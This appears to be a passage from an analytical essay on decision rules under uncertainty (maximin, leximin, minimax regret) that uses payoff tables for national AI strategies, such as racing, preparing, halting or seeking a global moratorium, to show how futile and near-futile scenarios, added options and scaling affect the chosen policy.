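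Leximin does not solve the problem for nearly futile scenarios. With Hopeless payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, the worst payoffs are no longer equal, so leximin never compares the second-worst ones and picks Race. An arbitrarily small change in the Hopeless column can therefore move the choice from Prepare to Race. Leximin also rejects the study that reveals the true scenario, since −1 is still worse than 0.

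Another drawback of leximin is that listing a scenario twice can change how it ranks the options. Suppose option A scores 10 in the first scenario and 20 in the second, while option B scores 20 and 10. Leximin ranks them equally. If the planner lists the first scenario twice, the scores from lowest to highest become 10, 10 and 20 for A and 10, 20 and 20 for B, so leximin prefers B. A planner would therefore have to decide whether two similar futures count as one scenario or two.

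### Maximin as a precaution

Maximin is most defensible when a planner wants protection from the worst outcome and cannot say how likely it is. Wald thought the rule reasonable when no prior probabilities were available. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces it to John von Neumann's game theory. Under maximin, the planner treats nature as an opponent that will respond to any choice with the scenario that harms the planner most.

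Maximin makes sense against a real opponent, who would choose the Hopeless scenario every time if they could. Racing would then be the best reply if it scored 3 and the other strategies scored 1 and 0. But nobody chooses whether alignment is possible, and if the planner has some chance of being in the Solvable scenario, planning as though an enemy had ruled it out wastes that chance. Machine-learning researchers meet a similar problem when they train systems on worst-case tasks, some of which are impossible.

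Maximin does give useful protection when the planner's choice can change the outcome of the worst scenario. Suppose that alignment is impossible, but other countries would stop developing AI if this one did. Racing and preparing both end in catastrophe and score 0, while Halt alone avoids it and scores 15, because people survive without most of the benefits of AI. If the planner adds this scenario to Solvable and Rival, maximin picks Halt alone, whose worst payoff is 10. Minimax regret still picks Prepare, even though it leads to catastrophe in the new scenario, because Prepare's regret there is 15, less than its regret of 20 in Rival.

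A defender of minimax regret can answer that survival should score much more than 15 in that scenario. If Halt alone scored above 60 there, minimax regret would pick it too. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the planner can put a sensible number on survival. Maximin needs only the judgement that survival is better than catastrophe, which is an advantage when nobody agrees on the number. But maximin loses this advantage if the planner also lists the Hopeless scenario, because every option's worst payoff is then 0. Leximin keeps the advantage because Halt alone has the highest second-worst payoff.

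Ignoring evidence can also be a reasonable precaution. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers someone who knows the overall probabilities of an outcome but not how a particular signal relates to it. The best action given those probabilities has the same expected payoff whatever the relationship is, while any other action does worse under some possible relationship. The paper concludes that ignoring the signal is then the minimax choice. The ladder test is different because the person knows how often the test is wrong.

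### Evidence that minimax regret also ignores

The objection about evidence also applies to minimax regret, although Savage believed it did not. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) proved that for any table with at least three scenarios, whether it contains payoffs or regrets, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultrapessimistic. This was Savage's word for ignoring relevant evidence. Parmigiani also gave an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not.

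This can happen in the AI example if we replace the two futile scenarios with one in which AI progress stalls, so that racing is safer.

| Option | Solvable | Rival | Stall | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 20 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

For 1 point, the planner can find out whether progress will stall. If it will not, the planner still does not know whether the Solvable or the Rival scenario is true. The sensible plan is to race if progress will stall and prepare otherwise, which scores 79, 49 and 59 in the three scenarios. Under maximin, the planner gets the information, because the plan's worst payoff is 49, against 45 for Prepare. Under minimax regret, the planner does not, because the plan's maximum regret is 21, against 20 for Prepare. The information would gain the planner 14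 points in the Stall scenario, but the largest regret comes from the Rival scenario, where the information does not help. The same would be true if the planner could choose by lottery.

Guggenberger and colleagues found a more serious failure when the goal is to improve the median or another quantile of the results instead of the average. Suppose results run from 0 to 1 and the median under the existing treatment is known to be 0.6. Never adopting the new treatment has a maximum regret of 0.4, since the new median could be as high as 1. Any rule that sometimes adopts it has a maximum regret of at least 0.6. Minimax regret therefore never adopts the new treatment, whatever the trial finds. If the known median is below 0.5, always adopting the new treatment minimizes maximum regret, again whatever the trial finds. When a trial compares two treatments whose medians are both unknown, every rule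 has a maximum regret of 1, so the criterion can't distinguish between them.

Averages can cause problems too. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when even unlimited data would leave it quite unclear whether a policy helps, infinitely many rules can share the smallest maximum regret. These rules can recommend different actions from the same data, though all of them use it.

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defends Savage's preference for minimax regret against Parmigiani. In some problems, a planner using maximin would value no experiment, but one can always design an experiment that a planner using minimax regret would value. The example with the Hopeless column is such a problem, because no study can raise the worst payoff above 0, while a study that distinguishes Solvable from Rival reduces the maximum regret.

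Sadler also points out that expected-value planners sometimes refuse to pay for relevant evidence. Suppose a planner thinks Solvable and Rival are equally likely, and a report will move the probability of Rival to either 40% or 60%. Prepare has the higher expected value in both cases, since Race does better only when the probability of Rival is above 75%, so the report is worth nothing to this planner either.

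## A scenario is futile only relative to a list of options

The Hopeless column contains only zeros because the only options listed are Race, Prepare and Halt. An option that averted the catastrophe would put a higher number in the column, and the scenario would then count in the minimax regret calculation. Whether a scenario is futile therefore depends on which options the planner has thought to include.

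### What "nothing helps" can mean

Someone who calls a future hopeless could be making any of three claims:

- No option on the list improves the outcome.
- Nothing the planner could do would improve it, including actions that are not on the list.
- Nothing that anyone could do would improve it.

If nobody can improve the outcome of a scenario, then the planner can't, and neither can any option on the planner's list. But when every listed option fails, the planner or a larger group may still be able to improve the outcome. A government comparing three budgets for safety research may find that all of them fail if alignment is impossible, without having considered restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. One government may also be unable to prevent a catastrophe that twenty governments could prevent together.

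The proof that a futile scenario adds no regret requires only that no option on the list improves the outcome. Suppose every option on the list scores $k$ in a scenario, and the planner adds an option that scores $v$ there. The existing options still have zero regret in that scenario if $v \le k$, but each has a regret of $v-k$ if $v > k$.

In Default success, the listed options already score 100, the top of the scale, so adding another option cannot give them any regret. In Hopeless, they score 0, so adding any option that scores above 0 gives all of them regret.

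### Adding a global moratorium

Suppose an adviser proposes a global moratorium on developing more capable AI, as the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advocate. The moratorium scores 60 in the Hopeless scenario, because nobody builds the fatal system and people live on without most of the benefits of AI. In Default success it scores 50, because the world gives up benefits it could safely have had. It scores 55 in Solvable and 45 in Rival. The regrets are now as follows.

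| Option | Solvable | Rival | Default success | Hopeless | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt alone | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Global moratorium | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

None of Prepare's payoffs has changed, but its maximum regret has risen from 20 to 60, and minimax regret picks the moratorium.

The choice now depends on the 60 points that the other options lose in Hopeless and the 50 that the moratorium loses in Default success, both from columns that used to be futile. If the planner scored survival without AI at 45 instead of 60, Prepare would win with a maximum regret of 45, against 50 for the moratorium. The score for extinction also matters now. Entering minus 1,000 for the three original options in Hopeless used to make no difference, but with the moratorium on the list it gives each of them a regret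 of 1,060.

A planner who had dropped Default success as futile would have to restore it. Without that column, and with survival at 45, the moratorium's maximum regret would be only 25, and minimax regret would wrongly pick the moratorium over Prepare.

The Hopeless column also makes Race and Prepare tie. Both score 0 there, so both have a maximum regret of 60, although Prepare scores 60 more than Race in Solvable and only 20 less in Rival. Halt alone has the same maximum regret, even though Prepare dominates it. As under maximin, the column can create ties among these three options but can't reverse their order.

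The tie matters if negotiations fail and the planner needs a fallback. Removing the moratorium from the list restores the maximum regrets of 60, 20 and 60, so Prepare again has the lowest.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

An option that the planner rejects can still change the choice among the others. This is stranger than returning to Prepare once the moratorium is gone, since in that case the moratorium was the chosen option. Suppose the moratorium scores only 30 in Default success. Its maximum regret is then 70, so the planner rejects it, but Prepare, Race and Halt alone still tie at 60. The planner is now indifferent between those three, whereas the rule picked Prepare before the adviser proposed the moratorium.

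This is how minimax regret violates Milnor's row adjunction axiom, which critics usually call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954 with a case in which minimax regret picks the third of four strategies but switches to the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He called this "very serious". Manski, who quotes the passage, notes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond a feeling about how a reasonable rule would behave.

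Anderson and Zachary prove that someone who can add an option to the list can make almost any existing option win, provided it is the single best one in some scenario. They do this by adding an option that does extremely well in that scenario and badly in all the others. In the original table with only Solvable and Rival, adding an option that scores 10 in Solvable and 130 in Rival makes Race the winner. Race's maximum regret is then 60, compared with 80 for Prepare, 120 for Halt alone and 70 for the new option.

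A score of 130 is above the top of the scale. No added option with payoffs between 0 and 100 can put Race ahead of Prepare in this table, so planners who fix the scale before inviting proposals get some protection. In other tables, an option within the scale could still reverse the choice.

Public planners have reason to worry that adding an option can change which of the others minimax regret selects. Britain's electricity grid operator has used the rule in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start, and firms that propose projects have an interest in the result. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the rule selects projects X and Y, but if project Z is also available, the rule selects only Y. Z improves the best achievable result in one scenario, which raises the regret of building X and Y together, even though the planner doesn't build Z.

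Comparing options in pairs can even produce a cycle. Suppose that in three scenarios, option A has payoffs of 0, 10 and 30, option B has 10, 30 and 0, and option C has 30, 0 and 10. If only two are available, minimax regret picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Other ways of combining regrets don't solve the problem without bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise a continuous function of the regrets which never falls when a regret rises. With at least three options, any such rule that satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, interprets the failure of independence as a sign that the planner faces ambiguity, meaning that they have no single set of probabilities.

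Anderson and Zachary suggest a partial remedy, measuring each option against the median payoff in a scenario instead of the best, so that one extreme proposal has little influence. But in the Hopeless scenario the four payoffs are 0, 0, 0 and 60, so the median is 0 and the three original options have no regret there. The rule picks Prepare, which has a maximum regret of 0, compared with 50 for the moratorium. A planner using the median is harder to manipulate, but would also disregard the only proposal that prevents the catastrophe.

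Minimax regret still ignores an added option that is not the best in any scenario. Gulko and Leung point out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller adds an inferior version of a product to make another version look attractive.

### Why a better option might be relevant

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the moratorium was relevant all along, because it shows that 60 points were achievable in Hopeless. Prepare looked nearly optimal in every scenario only because the list left out the moratorium, which reveals Prepare's largest shortfall.

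A new option can provide evidence about which scenario is true. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, which suggest a good kitchen. The moratorium proposal, however, provides no evidence about whether alignment is possible, so critics can ask why it should affect a comparison between Race and Prepare, neither of which becomes better or worse in any scenario.

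Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, answers that a planner has only one choice to make. A farmer deciding which crop to plant wants a good profit from the crops available this year, and gains nothing from choosing consistently across other possible lists. Manski therefore judges a rule by its results in the actual decision, where minimax regret passes a basic test. If one option alone minimizes maximum regret, no other option dominates it. If several options tie, as Race, Prepare and Halt do when they are the only options, the planner can normally find one among them that nothing dominates. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more broadly that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives or values.

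This answers the charge of irrationality well, but it doesn't restore the lost information about Race and Prepare. A planner can recover that information only by looking at more than the maximum regret, for instance by comparing the second-largest regrets, which are 60 for Race, 20 for Prepare and 60 for Halt alone.

### A moratorium that nobody could bring about

The defence works only if the better option was achievable. Suppose someone lists a miracle that scores 100 in every scenario. The regret of every other option is then 100 minus its payoff, so minimax regret ranks the real options by their worst payoffs, exactly as maximin does. Race, Prepare and Halt alone would all tie with a maximum regret of 100, because each scores 0 in the Hopeless column. Manski's principle that advice should refer only to the choice the planner actually faces excludes the miracle, and also a moratorium that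 nobody could bring about.

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) distinguish between the options a planner can choose and the options the planner measures regret against. Most discussions treat these as a single list. Halpern and Leung ask whether the second list should include forgone opportunities, which were once available but no longer are.

Their example is a student with an exam in two days. Suppose each day of play is worth 10 points. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns 25 and never studying loses 15. If the exam is easy, only the play counts. Playing today and studying tomorrow has the smallest maximum regret, 15, against 20 for each of the other plans. The next day, if the student compares only the two remaining options, studying has a maximum regret of 10 and playing has 5, so the student plays again. If the student still includes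 studying on both days in the comparison, studying has 15 and playing has 20, so the student keeps to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping the original list of options prevents such reversals as long as the chooser learns nothing new.

For a country whose chance of a moratorium has passed, the case for keeping the old list is weaker. Measured against the lost moratorium, all three remaining options tie with a maximum regret of 60. Halpern and Leung suggest multiplying the regret measured against a forgone option by a weight. Any weight below 1 on the moratorium gives Prepare the lowest maximum regret again, because its regret in Hopeless falls below 60 while Race still has a regret of 60 in Solvable.

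A single country also cannot choose a moratorium by itself. It can only seek one, and whether other countries would agree is part of the scenario. Suppose that seeking a treaty produces the moratorium's payoffs if they would agree. If they would refuse, the country falls back on preparing and scores 5 points less because of the delay, except in Hopeless, where it scores 0 anyway. The table shows each option's maximum regret across the four original scenarios, first if others would agree and then if they would refuse.

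| Option | Others would agree | Others would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 60 | 20 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 60 |
| Seek a treaty | 50 | 25 |

If the planner is sure that others would refuse a treaty, Hopeless is futile for this country, and Prepare has the lower maximum regret, 20 against 25. If the planner lists both refusal and agreement as possibilities, the maximum regret is 60 for Prepare and 50 for seeking a treaty, so minimax regret recommends seeking one. It would do so even if the planner thought the chance of agreement was one in a million. Leaving out probabilities protects the planner from arguments about the likelihood of doom, but it also gives a barely possible treaty as much influence as a likely one.

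### Finding the missing option

Before calling a scenario futile, a planner should ask which option is missing from the list. The search can be fairly narrow, because a new option can change the choice among the existing ones only if it would beat all of them in some scenario. Adding another variant of Race that also ends in catastrophe in Hopeless changes nothing in that scenario. A useful place to start is the cause of the catastrophe. If it happens because someone builds a system that nobody can control, the planner should ask who could stop the builder and whether the planner could influence them.

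Decision theory does not help a planner search for new options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the decision maker starts from a predetermined set of choices. A column of zeros therefore shows that the listed options fail equally, and a planner needs separate evidence to conclude that every other option would fail too.

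Whether a scenario is futile also depends on who is making the decision. An adviser to one ministry may correctly treat the Hopeless scenario as futile if nothing the ministry can do would affect other countries. An adviser to a summit of the countries that develop advanced AI can't, because the summit could adopt the moratorium.

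## When a nearly futile scenario changes the verdict

A planner often cannot call a scenario futile, because some option would do slightly better in it than the rest. With the Hopeless column at 3, 1 and 0, Prepare had a regret of 2 there and was still the minimax regret choice. The difference needed to change the choice depends on the regrets in the rest of the table, and the planner can calculate it exactly.

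### The displacement condition

Let $a$ be the option that minimax regret picks before the planner adds scenario $n$, and let $M(o)$ be the maximum regret of option $o$ at that point, so that $M(a) < M(b)$ for every other option $b$. With $n$ in the table, the maximum regret of each option becomes the larger of $M(o)$ and $R(o,n)$. Option $b$ then beats $a$ exactly when

$$R(a,n) > M(b) \quad\text{and}\quad R(a,n) > R(b,n)$$

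With the new scenario included, $b$'s maximum regret is at least $M(b)$, which is already above $M(a)$. So if $a$'s new maximum is higher than $b$'s, it must come from the new scenario, which means it equals $R(a,n)$ and exceeds both $M(b)$ and $R(b,n)$. Conversely, if $R(a,n)$ exceeds both of those numbers, it exceeds $b$'s new maximum regret, which is the larger of the two.

Option $a$ can therefore lose its place only if its regret in the new scenario, $R(a,n)$, exceeds the maximum regret of the runner-up, the option with the second-lowest maximum regret. In the example, Race and Halt tie for runner-up at 60, so Prepare would have to fall more than 60 points short of the best payoff in the Hopeless scenario to lose its place. It falls 2 short. Exceeding the runner-up's maximum regret is not always enough, because the runner-up may do just as badly in the new scenario. But the option that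 does best there has no regret in that scenario, so it displaces $a$ whenever $R(a,n)$ exceeds that option's maximum regret in the other scenarios.

In an example from Puppe and Schlag, whether a small difference in the bad state matters depends on how much the options differ in the good state. One option yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, and another yields 1 and 10. The first has a maximum regret of 1 and the second of 10, so minimax regret picks the first. If the second option yielded 19.5 in the good state, its maximum regret would be 0.5, and minimax regret would pick it because of its one-point lead in the bad state.

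Adding more nearly futile scenarios with small regrets doesn't change the verdict, because minimax regret depends only on each option's largest regret, not on the total. If Prepare has a maximum regret of 20, adding fifty scenarios in which its regret is 2 leaves that maximum at 20.

The planner's possible loss is also limited when a nearly futile scenario changes the choice. Suppose the payoffs in $n$ differ by at most $d$. If $b$ displaces $a$, then $M(b) < R(a,n) \le d$, and $b$'s regret in $n$ is below $d$ too. So $b$ is less than $d$ points below the best payoff in every scenario, and switching from $a$ to $b$ always loses less than $d$. Maximin has no such limit. Under maximin, the same Hopeless column changed the choice to Race, for a gain of 2 points and a loss of 60 in the Solvable scenario.

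The same indifference is a drawback because it extends to differences that are not small. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, points out that once the rule has reached the smallest possible maximum regret, it no longer distinguishes between options that do well in the other cases and options that do badly. A careless version of Prepare that scored 65 instead of 80 in the Solvable scenario would have regrets of 15 and 20, and would tie with the original because both have a maximum regret of 20.

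### Close variants

A nearly futile scenario can easily change the verdict when the options are nearly the same. Suppose a government has already decided to prepare and is now choosing between the original plan and a slightly faster one.

| Option | Solvable | Rival | Maximum regret | Near-hopeless | New maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prepare faster | 77 | 52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

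Without the near-hopeless column, the original plan has the lower maximum regret, 2 against the faster plan's 3. Adding the column raises the original plan's maximum regret to 4, so the choice reverses. The loss from switching is necessarily small, and here the faster plan is 3 points worse in Solvable and better in the other two scenarios.

The result depends on whether Race is still on the short list. If it is, the best payoff in Rival is 70, so the maximum regret is 20 for the original plan and 18 for the faster one. The faster plan then wins even without counting the near-hopeless scenario, and a 4-point lead for the original plan in that scenario would not change the result. If a planner rejects Race and drops it before comparing the variants, the lead needed for the near-hopeless scenario to matter falls from 20 points to 3.

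The bar can also be low when the options are quite different but their maximum regrets are close. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, and five scenarios. Doing none of the projects has the lowest maximum regret, 9, and three other combinations have 10. Leaving out any one of the five scenarios changes the choice. For example, without the first scenario, the choice is X and Y together, with a maximum regret of 6. In the first scenario, X and Y together have a regret of 10, one more than the bar of 9, so including that scenario switches the choice to doing nothing.

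When options vary continuously, some runner-up is always almost identical to the choice. The spread a nearly futile scenario needs to change the verdict therefore falls to the chosen option's maximum regret, but no lower. If the planner could grade policies smoothly between Race and Prepare, the best blend would be a quarter of the way from Prepare to Race, with a regret of 15 in both Solvable and Rival. A Hopeless column with a spread of 3 still could not change that choice, because 3 is below 15.

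Adding a scenario changes the minimax regret choice, at least slightly, if that choice would have more regret in the new scenario than in any existing one, so extreme scenarios have great influence. Anderson and Zachary reanalyse a 2015 report in which Britain's electricity system operator recommended how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It had five main scenarios and 14 variations on them. The operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, and minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the variations, those with the highest and lowest costs at every level of capacity, determined that figure. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a choice of $n$ continuous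 quantities depends on at most $n+1$ scenarios. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

Savage thought that narrow wins of this kind counted against the minimax rule. Suppose a statistician estimates a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses and loses the square of the error, which is also the regret. The usual estimate is the share of heads, and the minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards one half. This lowers the largest expected loss by about 0.6%, but the minimax estimate does better only if the true chance is within 0.04 of one half. Its expected loss is 3.5% higher than the usual estimate's if the true chance is 0.6, and about 55% higher if it is 0.8. Savage concluded that the rule was "at best a rule of thumb", since few people would be confident enough that the coin was nearly fair. Neither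 estimate has an expected loss above 2.5 millionths, so the absolute stakes are tiny, but a planner who cares about proportional losses should check how narrow the deciding scenario is.

### A column on a larger scale

Adding a constant to a column changes none of its regrets, but multiplying the column by a positive constant multiplies every regret by that constant. Neither change affects the regrets in a strictly futile column, because they are all zero. The regrets in a nearly futile column are not all zero, so their size depends on the units in which the planner scores that column.

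The scores in Hopeless are 3, 1 and 0, which gives Prepare a regret of 2. That regret would have to be more than 30 times as large to exceed Race's maximum regret of 60. If the planner valued a little comfort before the end 31 times as much, the scores would be 93, 31 and 0, and Race would win with a maximum regret of 60 against 62 for Prepare. Calculating this factor is a quick way to test how far a verdict depends on a scoring judgement.

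Much larger factors are common when survival is at stake. Suppose Halt alone offers a 2% chance of survival in the Hopeless scenario and the other two options offer none. A planner who values survival at 10,000 enters 200 for Halt alone and 0 for the others.

| Option | Maximum regret elsewhere | Regret in Hopeless | New maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Prepare | 20 | 200 | 200 |
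| Halt alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Halt alone wins, and it would do so for any value of survival above 3,000. At 2,900, Prepare would win.

Whether this is a good reason to halt depends on what the scores in the other columns measure. If everyone survives in Solvable and Rival whatever the country does, and the options differ there only in prosperity, a 2% chance of survival may well be worth more than any of those differences. But the running example scores catastrophe at 0 and the best possible outcome at 100. Racing scores 20 in Solvable partly because it leaves too little time for alignment, so part of the gap between Race and Prepare is a difference in the chance of survival, and the planner has to revalue that part too. If the 60-point gap and Prepare's 20-point regret in Rival came entirely from such differences, they would become 6,000 and 2,000. The 200 points in Hopeless would then be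 too small to matter, and Prepare would win again. The planner gets the wrong answer by valuing survival at 10,000 in Hopeless and leaving it at 100 in the other columns.

Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms behind minimax regret single out the rule only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different scenarios overlap. Suppose payoffs are always between 0 and 3 in the bad scenarios and at least 10 in the good ones. A planner could then ignore either the bad scenarios or the good ones without violating any of the axioms. Comparing regrets across the two groups is an extra judgement that the planner has to defend separately.

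### Splitting a scenario in two

A small chance within a scenario counts for much more if the planner gives it its own column than if they average over it. Suppose that in the Hopeless scenario there is a 1% chance that halting alone gains enough time for a breakthrough that leads to the best possible outcome, worth 100 points. Averaging this chance into the Hopeless column adds 1 point to Halt alone. Treating it as a separate scenario adds a column in which Halt alone gets 100 points and the other options get 0.

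| Option | Maximum regret, chance averaged | Maximum regret, separate column |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 100 |
| Prepare | 20 | 100 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 60 |

Minimax regret picks Prepare in the first case and Halt alone in the second, although the planner has the same beliefs in both. Splitting the scenario multiplies the regret by 100, which is one divided by the 1% probability. The column duplication axiom does not prevent this, because it covers only splits into parts with the same payoffs, and here the payoffs differ.

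Planners usually average over chances whose probabilities they know and keep the rest as separate scenarios. Manski applies this convention to medical trials in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Each possible state of the world fixes the probabilities of the samples the trial might produce, so the planner averages over those samples within each state. The states themselves have no fixed probabilities, so the planner then looks for the largest regret across them. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), separates two kinds of modelling uncertainty. It collects 100 model structures from the published literature, averages over uncertain parameters within each one, and treats each structure as a separate scenario before applying minimax regret. If it had also treated every parameter value as a separate scenario,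 a single extreme value could have determined the recommended policy.

The British capacity report shows that the convention can be hard to follow. Its cost for each scenario already averages over chance shortages, but some of the 14 variations were milder or harsher winters, which planners could have weighted using weather records.

The convention doesn't settle the AI example, since there are no records from which to estimate the chance of a breakthrough. As a compromise, Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping each extreme scenario with a core scenario and limiting how probable the extreme one can be within its group. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret that those limits allow. If the planner is confident that a breakthrough has at most a 1% chance in the Hopeless scenario, Prepare's expected regret there is at most 1 and it remains the choice. Even if the planner will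 say only that a breakthrough is no more likely than not, Prepare's expected regret in the group is at most 50, and it still beats Race and Halt alone at 60. Halt alone wins only if the planner allows for a chance above 60%. The result no longer depends on how the planner divides the group into columns, but the planner has to accept one rough probability.

### When success and failure are far apart

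The question of scale does not arise in some problems. Savage, crediting John von Neumann, notes that if a venture can only succeed or fail, the planner can score success as 1 and failure as 0 without losing anything. Each payoff is then a probability of success, so the 2% chance of survival in the Hopeless scenario is worth 0.02.

Real successes and failures vary, and a theorem by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, allows for that. They were studying how to choose training tasks for AI agents, some of which may be impossible, but the theorem applies to any decision table. It has three conditions:

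- Every payoff is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and every success is better than every failure.
- The gap between the groups, $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max}$, is larger than the range of payoffs within either group.
- Some option is reliable, meaning that it succeeds in every scenario where any option succeeds.

If these conditions hold, any option that minimax regret picks is also reliable.

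The proof first bounds the reliable option's maximum regret. Where success is possible, that option and the best option both succeed, so its regret is at most $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$, which is less than $C$. Where success is impossible, every option fails, so its regret is at most $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$, which is also less than $C$. Its maximum regret is therefore below $C$. Minimax regret picks an option with the smallest maximum regret, so any option it picks also has a maximum regret below $C$. But an option that fails where another succeeds has a regret of at least $S_{\min} - F_{\max} = C$ in that scenario, so minimax regret cannot pick it.

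So differences between one failure and another can never lead a planner who uses minimax regret to give up an achievable success. They can still determine the choice between two reliable options, as the differences in the near-hopeless column did for the two versions of Prepare.

Dennis and colleagues give two examples in which other rules miss the reliable option. In the first example, one option scores 0 in both scenarios, and another scores 100 in one scenario and −1 in the other, where success is impossible. Maximin picks the option that never succeeds because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. In the second example, one option scores 75 in all five scenarios, and each of five other options scores 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the remaining four. If 75 or more counts as success, only the first option always succeeds. But when the scenarios are weighted equally, it averages 75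 and the others average 80, and no other set of probabilities makes it the best choice either.

The other rule is not clearly wrong in the second example. A planner who thinks 100 is a third better than 75 may reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of failure. The objection is stronger when failure is irreversible, but then the planner should probably score failure far below 0.

The proof compares payoffs only within a scenario, so the second condition is stricter than it needs to be. It still works if the reliable option's maximum regret is smaller than the regret of any option that fails where success is possible. In the running example, if we count any payoff of at least 50 as a success, Prepare is reliable because it succeeds in Solvable, Rival and Default success. The theorem as stated does not apply, because successes range from 50 to 100 and the worst success is only 30 above the best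 failure, Race's 20 in Solvable. But Prepare's maximum regret is 20, while Race has a regret of 60 when it fails in Solvable and Halt alone has a regret of 60 when it fails in Rival. The weaker condition therefore holds, and minimax regret picks Prepare.

### Is there a reliable option in AI strategy?

The verdict changes if the standard of success rises from 50 to 60. Prepare then fails in Rival and Race fails in Solvable, and no option on the list is reliable. The theorem no longer determines which option the rule will pick. Minimax regret still picks Prepare here, but in other cases it may pick an option that fails in every scenario. Suppose racing scores 0 in Solvable and 100 in Rival, preparing scores 100 and 0, and a mixture of the two scores 40 in both. The maximum regrets are 100, 100 and 60, so the rule picks the mixture, even though it fails in both scenarios and each of the others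 succeeds in one.

If the planner scores outcomes strictly as 1 or 0 and has no reliable option, every option fails in some scenario where another succeeds. Every option then has a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret can't rank them, just as maximin can't in the Hopeless scenario. An option that succeeds in nine scenarios out of ten ties with one that succeeds in a single scenario, unless the planner can choose by lottery.

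The reliable option only has to succeed wherever success is possible, which is much easier than being the best option in every scenario. In a 1967 textbook, the statistician Thomas Ferguson called situations "rare and uninteresting" when one decision rule is best whatever the truth turns out to be, a remark that Dominitz and Manski quote in their paper on superintelligence. Whether any AI strategy meets the easier requirement depends mainly on what counts as success and who is choosing.

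If success means avoiding extinction, the strongest candidate is a global halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that strategies that continue development, such as building defences faster than attackers improve, all rely on alignment being relatively easy and on defensive technology keeping ahead. It considers a halt safer because a halt depends on neither, and suggests that companies could switch to a halt if they found alignment difficult. On this view, a halt avoids extinction even if alignment is hard, in which case the other strategies would fail.

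That makes a halt reliable only for a group that can bring one about. If a single country halts, the others may not follow, and if a reckless rival then takes the lead, the country may face a catastrophe that racing or preparing would have prevented. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argues that racing is not always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium serves its interests under specific conditions. If racing is better under some conditions and a moratorium under others, neither is likely to be reliable for one country choosing alone.

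A wider standard of success makes the problem harder even for a group. If a future without the benefits of advanced AI counts as a failure, a halt fails in the Default success scenario, where every other option succeeds. If such a future counts as a modest success, say 50 out of 100, the range of successes is at least 50 points, as large as the gap between survival and extinction. The theorem then applies only to planners who think extinction is much worse than losing AI's benefits. Many people think so, but the example's 0-to-100 scale does not reflect that view.

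Learning which scenario holds before committing could supply the missing option, because the planner would then succeed in both by racing in Rival and preparing in Solvable. The study that reveals the true scenario for 1 point scores at least 69 wherever success is possible, so it is reliable even when success requires 60 points. Its maximum regret is 1, whereas failing where success is possible brings a regret of at least 20, the lowest being Prepare's in Rival.

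*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes the value of this information precise for AI agents in training. If an agent can see which task it faces, a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on any mix of tasks. If it cannot, some regret may be unavoidable, because two tasks can require different behaviour and the agent has to use one policy for both. The guarantee then weakens to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest regret achievable on the actual mix. In the original table, the smallest achievable maximum regret is 20 and each scenario has an option with no regret, so $g$ is 20 for any single scenario. A planner who cannot tell Solvable from Rival can be sure only that Prepare is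 within 20 points of the best option, and in Rival it is exactly 20 points short.

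## How expected value treats the same scenarios

A planner who is willing to assign probabilities can also ignore a strictly futile scenario. The difference in expected value between two options $a$ and $b$ is

$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]$$

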